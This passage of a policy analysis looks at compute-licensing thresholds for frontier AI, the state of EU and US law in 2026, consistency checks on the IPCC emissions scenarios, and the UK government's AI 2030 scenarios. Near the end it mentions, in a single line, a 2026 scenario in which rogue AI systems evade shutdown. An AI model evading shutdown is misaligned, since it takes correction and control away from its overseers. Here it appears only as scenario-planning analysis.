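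Neither forecast includes the number of developers, who are the ones that need licences. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. At the same ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. The real number would probably be lower, since established companies release new models every year.

Most of those 60 wouldn't be frontier developers. By 2028 the largest training runs should exceed 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the lower threshold. Epoch AI expects 11 notable models in 2030 to be trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, or 56 in its aggressive scenario. Unless investment spreads as widely as in that scenario, there will be more than twenty frontier developers only if followers can keep up using much smaller runs. A scenario that combines "many" developers with licensing therefore usually has to assume that followers can copy the leaders with little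 compute, and its licensing threshold has to cover those followers.

### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning examine an alternative that rises with the largest training run so far and covers only models within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028, which a small agency could handle, though the 90% intervals are wide, from about 6 to 35.

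However, a licensing threshold that rises with the frontier stops covering older capabilities. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and licensing begins at that level. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so after three years a threshold tied to the frontier would have risen to about 10²⁸. Over the same period, the compute needed for the capability would have fallen to 3.7 × 10²⁴ if it falls threefold a year, or 2.4 × 10²² if it falls 16-fold. To keep covering the capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to match. It would then need to find training runs that use about 1,200 chips at the slower rate of decline, or about eight at the faster rate.

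A compute threshold that rises with the frontier is enough if the main concern is what unprecedented models might do. But if some existing capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, even though smaller training runs are harder to find. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its computation limit to compensate for such improvements.

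A regulator can use both kinds of threshold together, for example by requiring a licence near the frontier and reporting at lower levels of compute. In a scenario with many developers, the reports would give the regulator a list of those about to need a licence.

### The law in December 2026

No current law in the European Union or the United States is a compute licence. The table covers the main rules and proposals.

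| Rule or proposal | Status | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force, enforceable since August 2026 | notification and reporting duty, with safety duties |
| California's frontier safety law | in force | publication and reporting duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | registration and reporting duty |
| Illinois's frontier safety law | enacted | safety rules without a licence |
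| US diffusion rule | withdrawn | export licence |
| White House accord | signed September 2026 | voluntary commitment that includes an audit |
| FRONTIER Act | introduced July 2026 | audit and reporting duty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | introduced September 2026 | licence |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It doesn't have to wait for permission. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the provider's obligations as model evaluation, risk mitigation, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that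 its AI Office can now enforce the rules for these models.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations. The European system therefore already combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capabilities, and a licence could do the same.

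California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists Illinois alongside these two states as having a frontier safety law.

Federal policy has moved away from compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 used the same figure to define "controlled models". Its licensing requirements covered only exports of chips and model parameters, so American developers could still train models without permission. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May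 2025. Executive Order 14409 now rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls and an external auditor. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece calling for public licensing, points out that it is voluntary and nonbinding.

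The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but let developers train models without a license. Developers would have to publish information, write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, and the federal law would take over the role of the three state laws. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a similar power to block unsafe models. Such powers let a government stop a particular project, but developers may proceed until it does.

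Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a true licensing bill. It would pause development of models at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and rules in place, and the department would adjust that threshold every year. After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both versions of the bill remain in committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then have a majority, but the president has ruled out this kind of licence.

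Even if the bill passed, it would not bind every frontier developer. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, five are based outside the United States: ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco. A national licence can be effective at home while the number of frontier developers grows abroad, which is another reason to give each major jurisdiction its own regime variable.

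### Objections to training thresholds

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which trains its own models. Cohere's summary of her essay for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws a milder conclusion. It recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of selecting models for scrutiny.

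Compute used after training creates a further problem, because a model can often solve harder tasks if it spends more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one above it. In one of its examples, performance kept improving as compute per answer grew 10,000-fold. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a capability that might take 10²⁶ operations of training in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that thinks for longer. Ansari also finds that existing thresholds do not count compute used after training.

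This is a serious objection to training thresholds but a weaker one to compute licensing in general, because extra thinking also needs chips. If each answer takes 10,000 times as much computation, the same hardware can serve only one ten-thousandth as many requests, so anyone who wants such capabilities on a large scale needs a large data centre. A licence for large clusters would cover this use, which a licence for training runs would miss. Even a cluster licence would not stop somebody who needs just a few very good answers.

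Monitoring how people use models is also harder than monitoring training. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor use and finds that commercial technology exists for 15. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Privacy is a bigger problem too, because the regulator would see individual requests.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe thresholds as one tool among many and expect capability tests to supplement them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models deserve attention first.

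That is a good defence of the EU's approach, where the threshold works as a filter and the Commission can still designate a model that the filter misses. It is a weaker defence of licensing that aims to keep a capability from spreading, because a single developer below the threshold can publish an open-weight model that anyone can use. The case for thresholds as a filter therefore doesn't justify assuming in a scenario that they will also stop a capability from spreading.

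### A treaty with strict limits

Some proposals are meant to keep the barrier effective by regulating much more than large training runs. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Many existing models exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴.

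*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. Only four set compute thresholds, and their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's proposal has the lowest limit and also regulates clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the hardware limit helps enforce the training limit.

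The agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a capability fell 16-fold a year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in 20 months. Slower algorithmic progress would keep the ceiling meaningful for longer. In the example's terms, the restriction is meant to keep compute intensity at "costly to copy" so that licensing can stay effective.

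Treaty limits on research make the scenario more coherent, but its author then has to explain how governments enforce those limits, as well as how they count chips. Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors would have to control algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues rate low on detectability and excludability. Those same weaknesses made compute look like the better target.

### How licensing changes the number of developers

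Licensing can reduce the number of developers by refusing applications or making entry more expensive. Kumar and Manning note that regulation could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive. The cost of compliance would hardly matter to a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run, but it could deter a follower that spends a few million. The number of developers might therefore fall most where models are cheap to copy.

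A scenario could start with thirty developers when licensing begins and end with eight. It could then include both many developers and effective licensing without contradiction, because the number of developers falls over time.

A strict ceiling on training compute can have the opposite effect. In the previous section's model, followers stay behind because the leader keeps moving on. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ operations, the leaders can no longer use their larger budgets, while followers continue to improve until they reach the same ceiling. Licensing could therefore lead to many frontier developers. They would all need the licensor's permission, so the combination of many developers and effective licensing would be stable as long as chips stayed under control.

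The matrix should therefore mark the pairing of many developers with effective licensing as strained, as it does the pairing of a lasting leader with cheap copying. This restores one configuration, the one with cheap copying, and brings the total to 19. An author who uses that configuration has to either put the followers' runs above the threshold and keep them there as copying gets cheaper, or accept that the licence controls only who sets the next record.

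## A retrospective check of the IPCC emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios. Climate models need estimates of future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on how population, wealth, technology and energy use develop over the century. The report supplied four storylines about these developments. Researchers later checked the consistency of this influential set with cross-impact balances (CIB). They found that some storylines were much less consistent than others and that the set neglected one important kind of future.

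### How the IPCC wrote its storylines

The IPCC's team used intuitive logics, an approach to scenario writing that Shell helped develop. Lloyd and Schweizer (2013) describe how it works in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*. A group of experts picks the two most important uncertainties, gives each two opposite outcomes, and then writes a story for each of the four combinations.

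The IPCC's group asked whether the world would globalise or turn to regional protectionism, and whether governments would pursue conventional economic growth or sustainable development:

| | Globalised world | Regional world |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional development | A1 | A2 |
| Sustainable development | B1 | B2 |

For each storyline, the group set trends for population, economic growth, energy intensity, carbon intensity, fossil fuel supplies and land use. In A2, for example, globalisation reverses, which slows economic growth and keeps population growth high, while the world still relies on cheap fossil fuels. In B1, the economy grows quickly, population growth is low and the world shifts away from fossil fuels. The IPCC divided A1 into three groups by energy technology: fossil-intensive (A1FI), non-fossil (A1T) and balanced (A1B).

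Computer models then turned the storylines into emissions figures. According to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, one purpose of the storylines was to make the assumptions more consistent with each other. But the group judged consistency by discussion, so outsiders couldn't see how strongly one assumption was supposed to influence another. The IPCC also acknowledged that modelling teams had to interpret the storylines, partly subjectively, to put numbers on them. It presented all the storylines as equally plausible, as is usual in intuitive logics.

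### Consistent futures that the set left out

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the published storylines with CIB and searched for consistent alternatives. Lloyd and Schweizer report that the search covered 1,728 combinations. Schweizer and Kriegler also repeatedly changed the scores to see which results depended on them.

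The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. Across all combinations, many more high-emissions futures than low-emissions futures were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, even when the scores changed. Sustainable futures had low or marginal consistency unless global environmental policy strongly promoted efficient energy use and a move away from fossil fuels. The published scenarios underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive development.

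Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from an earlier stage of the work. The futures with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, in the A1T group, became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of environmental policy. Some very carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, although their emissions might exceed anything in the IPCC's set. She interprets the less consistent storylines as unstable or transitional, which makes them poor descriptions of trends meant to last for decades.

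An author could repair A1T by explaining why environmental policy is so strong in that world. The omission is harder for readers to deal with than a weak storyline they can read and question, because they may never think of the missing future. A government that planned for the published range might have underestimated how high emissions could go.

How the IPCC built the set may help explain the omission. Intuitive logics requires four strongly contrasting stories, so the IPCC balanced two fossil-fuelled worlds with two sustainable ones, even though far more of the consistent combinations had high emissions. Politics may have contributed too. Lloyd and Schweizer cite Girod and Flueeler, who warned that each government reviewing IPCC reports wants the storyline that fits its worldview to lead to low emissions.

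Schweizer adds that her results anticipated later observations, in which global emissions tracked the highest rates the IPCC had considered. This is only modest support for the check, because a few years of emissions are weak evidence about a whole century, and the same growth would have fitted several of the futures she examined.

*The consistency of the IPCC SRES scenarios consistent with recent literature* found that the scenarios largely agreed with data for 1990–2000 and with later projections, with exceptions such as population growth in some regions. This agreement doesn't show that the scenarios are internally consistent, because a scenario can match the data for its first decade and still combine assumptions that contradict each other by 2060.

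Lloyd and Schweizer also argue that the IPCC already had enough information in the 1990s to know that high-emissions futures were more likely without global climate policy. That may well be true, but the number of consistent combinations doesn't prove it, because the count depends on how the analyst divides up the states. In the AI example, one of the four consistent configurations has cheap training. Suppose an analyst split that state into "cheap because of better algorithms" and "cheap because performance has hit a ceiling", and gave both new states the original state's scores. Two of the five consistent configurations would then have cheap training, so the split alone would raise its share from 25% to 40%.

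### Checking before writing the stories

Schweizer and Brian O'Neill then applied CIB to the next generation of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, while researchers were still developing them. The framework already called for five types of world, differing in how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changing climate (adaptation). Schweizer and O'Neill wanted to know which social and economic trends would produce each type.

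Schweizer and O'Neill began by asking 74 experts which factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. The respondents most often chose income per capita (84%), extreme poverty (76%) and population (68%). Schweizer and O'Neill left out factors that fewer than a quarter of the respondents chose, except educational attainment (24%), which they kept because participants at an earlier workshop had discussed it at length. This left 13 factors, each with a low, medium or high trend.

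Thirteen factors with three states each form 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. The matrix needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores. Nineteen experts supplied them, each scoring only the parts in their own field. Lloyd and Schweizer report that an expert could give 108 scores, enough to cover one factor's influence on the other twelve, in about an hour.

Schweizer and O'Neill calculated the inconsistency of every combination and kept the 1,000 most consistent, about 0.06% of the total. These had inconsistencies between 0 and 9, while the worst combinations had 93 or more. They chose the cut-off of 1,000 for practical reasons and later suggested that looking at more combinations would have improved the study.

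To sort the 1,000 combinations into the five types, they rated how much of a challenge each trend posed and added the ratings with equal weights. All five types had consistent examples. In 850 of the 1,000 combinations, the challenges to mitigation and adaptation were both low, both medium or both high. Mixed worlds, where one challenge is much greater than the other, were rarer, though different weights could produce more of them.

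The most useful result was that adaptation was consistently difficult in worlds with poor governance, even when emissions were low. Governance here includes political stability and control of corruption. Earlier climate scenarios had treated it superficially, partly because it is hard to include in an economic model. Most of the experts who supplied scores had never modelled it either, but they expected it to affect their own fields. A systematic check can therefore identify missing variables in a scenario set, as well as missing combinations of existing variables.

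Some results were less secure. For many of the factors, Schweizer and O'Neill had scores from more than one expert, so they split the scores into two panels and ran the analysis twice. The two analyses gave similar results for governance but different results for innovation. In one, a society could become very good at inventing ways to cut emissions while remaining poor at adapting.

They also warn against reading too much into the worlds where decarbonising is hard but adapting is easy. These tended to have good governance and high population growth, but only because similar worlds without those features fell into other types. No chain of cause and effect explained the pattern, so an author who turned it directly into a story would have had to invent the reasons.

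### Whether a formal check is more objective

Lloyd and Schweizer argue that scientific assessments should prefer CIB to intuitive logics because it is more objective. They distinguish seven meanings of the word:

| Meaning | What it requires | How it applies to scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Others can inspect the work. | CIB records every score, while much of a workshop's reasoning stays in the participants' heads. |
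| Detached | Wishes don't determine the result. | Experts who score single influences have less control over which scenarios come out. |
| Unbiased | Errors don't lean in one direction. | In experiments, people estimated unknown quantities better after breaking the question into parts. |
| Procedural | The result is the same whoever follows the steps. | The same scores always produce the same consistent scenarios. |
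| Interactive | Peers can criticise the work and get a response. | Critics can change one score without reconvening the group. |
| Independently existing | The thing would exist without us. | Climate researchers treat a future without new policies as a control case. |
| Real | The thing exists, even if it depends on us, as dreams do. | Futures that people shape by their choices are also real. |

The strongest part of their case is that CIB records its assumptions publicly. Joseph Alcamo, who developed the approach of combining storylines with models, conceded that others find intuitive storylines hard or impossible to reproduce because the writers' assumptions remain unstated. With CIB, a reader who thinks environmental policy has more influence can change that score and see how this affects the scenarios.

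The evidence about bias is harder to apply. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a review of 136 studies in which formal procedures almost always predicted at least as well as human judgement. Those studies covered outcomes that researchers could check, such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. Nobody can yet check which scenarios for 2100 are right, so we can't use the review to judge whether CIB selects better ones.

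They also argue that groups lose information when confident or senior members dominate the discussion, and that scoring independently avoids this. Hundreds of experts could contribute to a matrix, but in the pathways study 19 experts gave between 108 and 216 scores each, or only 1.5 to 3 scores per cell on average. Unusual opinions and individual mistakes are both more likely to survive than in a workshop.

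Anyone can repeat a CIB calculation, but a different group of experts may supply different scores, as the disagreement over innovation showed. The claim that CIB is almost completely replicable therefore also needs qualification.

Defenders of intuitive logics reply that objectivity is the wrong standard. Cynthia Selin, for example, argues that scenarios are meant to lead to action, and that people take a story seriously when it fits their experience. The future also depends on what people choose to do, so a planner who wants to change it has no reason to be detached. Lloyd and Schweizer answer that climate assessments measure the effects of policies against a reference future, as an experiment compares a treatment with a control. If wishful thinking makes the reference future too optimistic, a policy will appear less necessary than it is.

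Lloyd and Schweizer limit their argument to scientific assessments. Intuitive logics can still suit a company that wants its managers to think about unfamiliar futures. The case for a formal check is strongest when people will use the scenarios to compare policies, because they need to know which results come from the policy and which from the story.

### Scores as judgements, and the problem of surprises

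A formal check can make judgements look more certain than they are. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collected objections from researchers who had used or studied the method. Eric Kemp-Benedict warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix affect the results, and that the formalism hides this. Others found that a group's "consensus" score may only reflect a majority vote or the influence of its most powerful members.

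CIB may also exclude the surprises that scenarios are supposed to prepare people for. Lloyd and Schweizer quote Postma and Liebl, who found it striking how often events occur that scenario writers had dismissed as inconsistent. They use this to criticize intuitive logics, but the criticism also applies to CIB if all the experts share a mistaken belief.

Until about 1980, for example, energy forecasters systematically underestimated how widely Americans would adopt energy-efficient technology by 2000. A panel of experts at the time might have scored economic growth as strongly promoting energy use. CIB would then have marked a future with strong growth and modest energy demand as inconsistent. Searching every combination would have found that future, but it would have ranked too low for anyone to write it up.

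One precaution is to let participants describe the futures they find interesting before anyone checks them, and then use CIB to identify what would prevent those futures. In the energy example, this would have led them to ask what could separate growth from energy use, and efficient technology would have been an obvious answer.

### Effects on later scenario work

Schweizer later concluded that both climate studies had made researchers more aware of what they miss when they model only the futures that seem obvious. CIB had shown the effects of social variables that the economic models left out, and had ranked far more combinations than a group could discuss. She recommends CIB as a supplement to detailed modelling, since a matrix of broad trends can't calculate emissions or the cost of a policy.

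The method has since spread in energy research. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues examined 16 studies that combined storylines with energy models and found that several built their storylines with CIB. One of these produced 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis and examined four in detail. More recently, Song, Zhang and Lu applied CIB to carbon neutrality scenarios in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*.

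Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Weimer-Jehle invented CIB, and Schweizer co-wrote both climate studies and the philosophical defence. But readers can accept the finding that the IPCC's set neglected some carbon-intensive futures without accepting all their claims about objectivity. Anyone who disputes the finding can point to the scores they would change.

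A similar check on AI scenarios should start with the published ones and then look for consistent futures that the set omits. Suppose a set contains these three scenarios, with inconsistencies taken from the earlier CIB example:

- costly to lead and to copy, a few developers, effective compute licensing (0)
- costly to lead but cheap to copy, many developers, effective compute licensing (5)
- cheap throughout, one lasting leader, no binding rules (6)

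Scoring these three scenarios would show that the last two need to be explained or revised. Only a search of all 27 configurations would show that three of the four consistent ones include rules on use, while none of the scenarios in the set does.

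## The UK government's AI 2030 Scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises British ministers on scientific evidence. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios of AI in 2030 so that officials could test policies against them. Its report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), combines expert workshops with general morphological analysis, so readers can compare its steps with those in the AI example.

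### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. For each heading it defined an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It admits that having only two outcomes per axis is unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of combinations.

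Next, GO-Science tested every outcome against every other using morphological analysis and impact mapping, which left 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science wrote a narrative for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every axis. On the access axis, 5 means open.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
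|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful but unreliable agents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Large companies' specialised systems replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems fuel fraud and espionage | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A large company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
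| AI Disappoints | Progress slows and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Five axes with two outcomes each form ten blocks of four cells, so the full consistency matrix has only 40 judgements. The chapters on method and evidence don't include the matrix, and the contents page lists no appendix for it. The method chapter also omits the 13 shortlisted combinations and the votes.

If GO-Science removed combinations only because they contained an impossible pair, it must have rejected at least four pairs, because no set of three leaves exactly 13 combinations. Many different sets of four would leave 13, so readers can't tell which pairs it rejected.

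GO-Science also doesn't explain why it eliminated each combination. It says only that they were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which merges two different tests. Johansen's criterion would remove only the incoherent ones.

### One axis for owners, access and compute

The access axis covers several things at once:

| | Controlled access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Mainly large technology companies | More start-ups and open-source developers |
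| How people run the models | Centrally, through the owner's interface | More often on their own machines |
| Investment per model | Higher | Lower |
| Compute needed | Higher | Lower |
| Supply of data, chips and algorithms | Constrained | Unconstrained |

Compute intensity and the number of actors therefore change together by definition. In the AI example they are separate variables, with nine pairs of values to judge. The 32 combinations here exclude any world with few owners and low compute needs, or with many owners and high compute needs. The assumed link may well be right in most cases, but the method can't test it.

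The access axis also has no obvious place for a world in which frontier models are expensive to train and concentrated in a few hands, as under controlled access, but cheap copies are plentiful a few months later, as under open access. A middle score could have represented this mixture, but access is the only axis on which all five scenarios score either 1 or 5.

Two of the narratives separate compute from ownership, which the axis combines. Unpredictable Advanced AI has the most open score, but chips are scarce, which drives open-source developers to find methods that need less compute. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes the large companies towards specialised systems with somewhat lower compute needs, but smaller developers still can't afford to compete. Both narratives are easy to follow, which suggests that compute and ownership should have been separate axes.

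GO-Science's updated scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), use six axes and move constraints such as compute and data to the capability axis, on the grounds that they correlate more directly with capability. The new distribution axis covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how open models compare with closed ones, and how affordable access is.

GO-Science now describes two opposite effects of tight constraints. High hardware costs may concentrate development in rich companies, but constraints severe enough to stall the leaders may let open-weight developers catch up. The old axis allowed only the first effect. The new axis still combines compute with capability, so a world that reaches very high capability with little compute is hard to place on it.

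### Regulation as the user's choice

The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they contain no new intervention by the UK government, so officials can add a proposed policy to each one and ask how it would perform. If a scenario already included a licensing law, they would be testing a second law on top of the first.

The scenarios therefore leave regulation mostly unspecified. The cooperation axis runs from countries taking their regulations in different directions to countries aligning them, so even its low end implies that some countries regulate. No scenario scores above 3 on this axis, so none shows close alignment. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the new system has passed agreed checks, but the narrative doesn't specify whether any law requires them.

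GO-Science also left out all largely benign futures, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need government action. This is an openly stated normative exclusion in Ritchey's sense, except that it removes futures for being too favourable.

### What the experts thought fitted together

In place of a matrix, GO-Science lists the outcomes that its experts considered "most strongly coherent" with each other:

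| Outcome | Fits best with |
|---|---|
| Higher capability | Controlled access, less safety, lower cooperation |
| Lower capability | Open access, less safety |
| Controlled access | Higher capability, higher use, higher cooperation |
| Open access | Lower capability, less safety |
| More safety | Higher use, higher cooperation |
| Less safety | Open access, higher capability |
| Higher use | Controlled access, more safety, higher cooperation |
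| Lower use | Open access, less safety |
| Higher cooperation | Controlled access, more safety, higher use |
| Lower cooperation | Less safety, higher capability |

The experts linked higher capability to controlled access because they expected large companies to drive fast progress, using large amounts of data and compute. If progress slowed, start-ups and open-source developers could catch up, so the experts linked lower capability to open access. They thought open access would reduce safety because scattered developers are harder to regulate, though more people could look for faults. They linked controlled access to cooperation because governments find it difficult to cooperate over technology that nobody controls.

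Some of these judgements conflict when combined. Higher capability fits controlled access, and controlled access fits higher cooperation, but higher capability fits lower cooperation because powerful systems could start an arms race. A scenario with high capability and controlled access therefore goes against one of these judgements whatever the level of cooperation, and its narrative needs to explain which influence is stronger.

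Without repeats, the table contains 14 of the 40 possible pairs. Each scenario has ten pairs, so a rough measure of its support is how many of them the experts favoured. By this count, no combination gets more than six, and three of the 32 get exactly six:

- higher capability, open access, less safety, lower use, lower cooperation
- the same combination with lower capability
- higher capability, controlled access, more safety, higher use, higher cooperation

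The first, Unpredictable Advanced AI, goes against the experts' judgement that higher capability fits controlled access, but its other assumptions support each other well. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge gets four. AI Disappoints gets two at most, depending on how one reads its middling score for cooperation. It also goes against the experts' judgement, because it combines low capability with controlled access. Its narrative partly departs from that combination, since open-source developers begin to catch up when the large companies stall.

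GO-Science deliberately excluded benign futures like the third combination on the list, which differs from Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge only in having high cooperation. The 2026 set includes a scenario closer to this combination, Augmented Growth, which has high security and shared international standards. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture.

The count weights every pair equally, and GO-Science describes its lists as a few key examples. A pair missing from the lists may still be possible, so the count can't rule out any scenario.

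### The five scenarios on the three variables

The narratives are detailed enough for a tentative coding. Considering only new British law, the regulatory regime in all five is "no binding rules".

| Scenario | Compute intensity | Actor count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Cheap throughout, after a late breakthrough | A few or many | Open-source developers reach the frontier with less compute, and the large companies follow within weeks |
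| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Costly to lead and to copy | A few | Small developers can't afford the data or compute |
| AI "Wild West" | Costly to lead but cheap to copy | Many | Large companies, start-ups and open-source developers compete in many countries |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Costly to lead and to copy | A few | The leading system needs vast compute, and other large companies are close behind |
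| AI Disappoints | Costly to lead but cheap to copy | A few | Large companies still lead, but open-source developers are gaining on them |

The coding for the AI "Wild West" and AI Disappoints scenarios is the least certain, because cheap copying is inferred from how smaller developers catch up.

None of the five scenarios contains a pair that the consistency matrix rules out. With the illustrative CIB scores, all five have an inconsistency of 1 to 3, which in four of them comes entirely from the missing regulation. GO-Science left regulation out on purpose, so its absence isn't a fault in the scenarios.

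Users can now do what the set was designed for and add effective compute licensing to each scenario:

- It fits AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, where a regulator would have a few large developers to watch.
- In AI "Wild West", it would have to cover many developers in countries that barely cooperate. This pair is strained even under good conditions.
- In AI Disappoints, a regulator could find the largest runs but not necessarily the smaller ones that copy them.
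- It fails in Unpredictable Advanced AI. The breakthrough there comes from combining several existing specialised systems into one agent, which might not need a large training run at all.

This result is useful to anyone designing a licence. But the scenarios in which licensing works differ from the one in which it fails in both compute needs and ownership, because one axis controls both. To find out which matters more, officials would have to write another scenario, such as one in which a few companies dominate even though training needs little compute.

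### High capability in open-source hands

Unpredictable Advanced AI needs the most explanation of the five, because it gives the best technology to the developers whom the experts expected to lag behind. The narrative offers a specific chain of events:

1. In 2025, conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and only the large companies can afford what is left.
2. Open-source researchers concentrate on methods that need less compute. Several prominent developers join them from the large companies because they dislike the concentration of power there.
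3. Progress at the large companies slows, since they still depend on more chips and data.
4. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine specialised systems into highly autonomous agents. The large companies hadn't fully expected this approach and take a few weeks to catch up.

This answers the experts' objection quite well. They expected high capability to come from large companies because they thought it would need a lot of compute, and the story removes that need. The story also doesn't require open-source developers to stay ahead, because by the time the large companies catch up, criminals and hostile states already have the agents and nobody can recall them.

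The story is less convincing about what happens once the method is public. Companies with far more compute could then use it to build something better, unless extra compute no longer helps. GO-Science's background assumptions for all five scenarios also include a few companies staying at or near the frontier. The scenario is therefore best understood as one moment in a transition, so its coding as "cheap throughout" is provisional, because that state has to hold for two years.

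By late 2026, there is some evidence for part of the mechanism. GO-Science notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. But a loose community of developers has not overtaken the leading laboratories. Open-weight models still trail the best closed models by some months, and the best open-weight models come from companies, several of which GO-Science describes as effectively public-private partnerships.

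One change could make the scenario consistent with this evidence. Open developers could follow closely behind closed ones instead of leading, because most of the scenario's harm comes from who has access to the agents. Governments and companies would then have a few months to prepare their defences after the closed version appeared, whereas in the original scenario they have no warning.

The 2026 set has no direct successor to this scenario. Its most open world, Open Frontier, scores 5 on distribution but only 1 on capability, in line with the experts' original judgement. Even a score of 1 means systems well beyond those of 2026, and Open Frontier still includes harms such as automated cyberattacks that last for weeks and rogue systems that evade shutdown.

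It's debatable whether GO-Science should have dropped the combination of very high capability and open models close behind. GO-Science acknowledges that the gap has narrowed despite rapid progress, which counts against the usual argument that open models catch up when progress slows. The Augmented Growth scenario partly covers the combination, with a middle score on both axes. A scenario that covered it fully would test policies harder, and recent evidence gives no strong reason to rule it out.

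### A set written to stretch its readers

GO-Science had little time to write the scenarios, which were meant to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It warns that it may have missed evidence and that parts of the scenarios could soon become outdated. In a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI, it thanks more than 50 experts for work between April and September 2023, "often with unreasonable deadlines".

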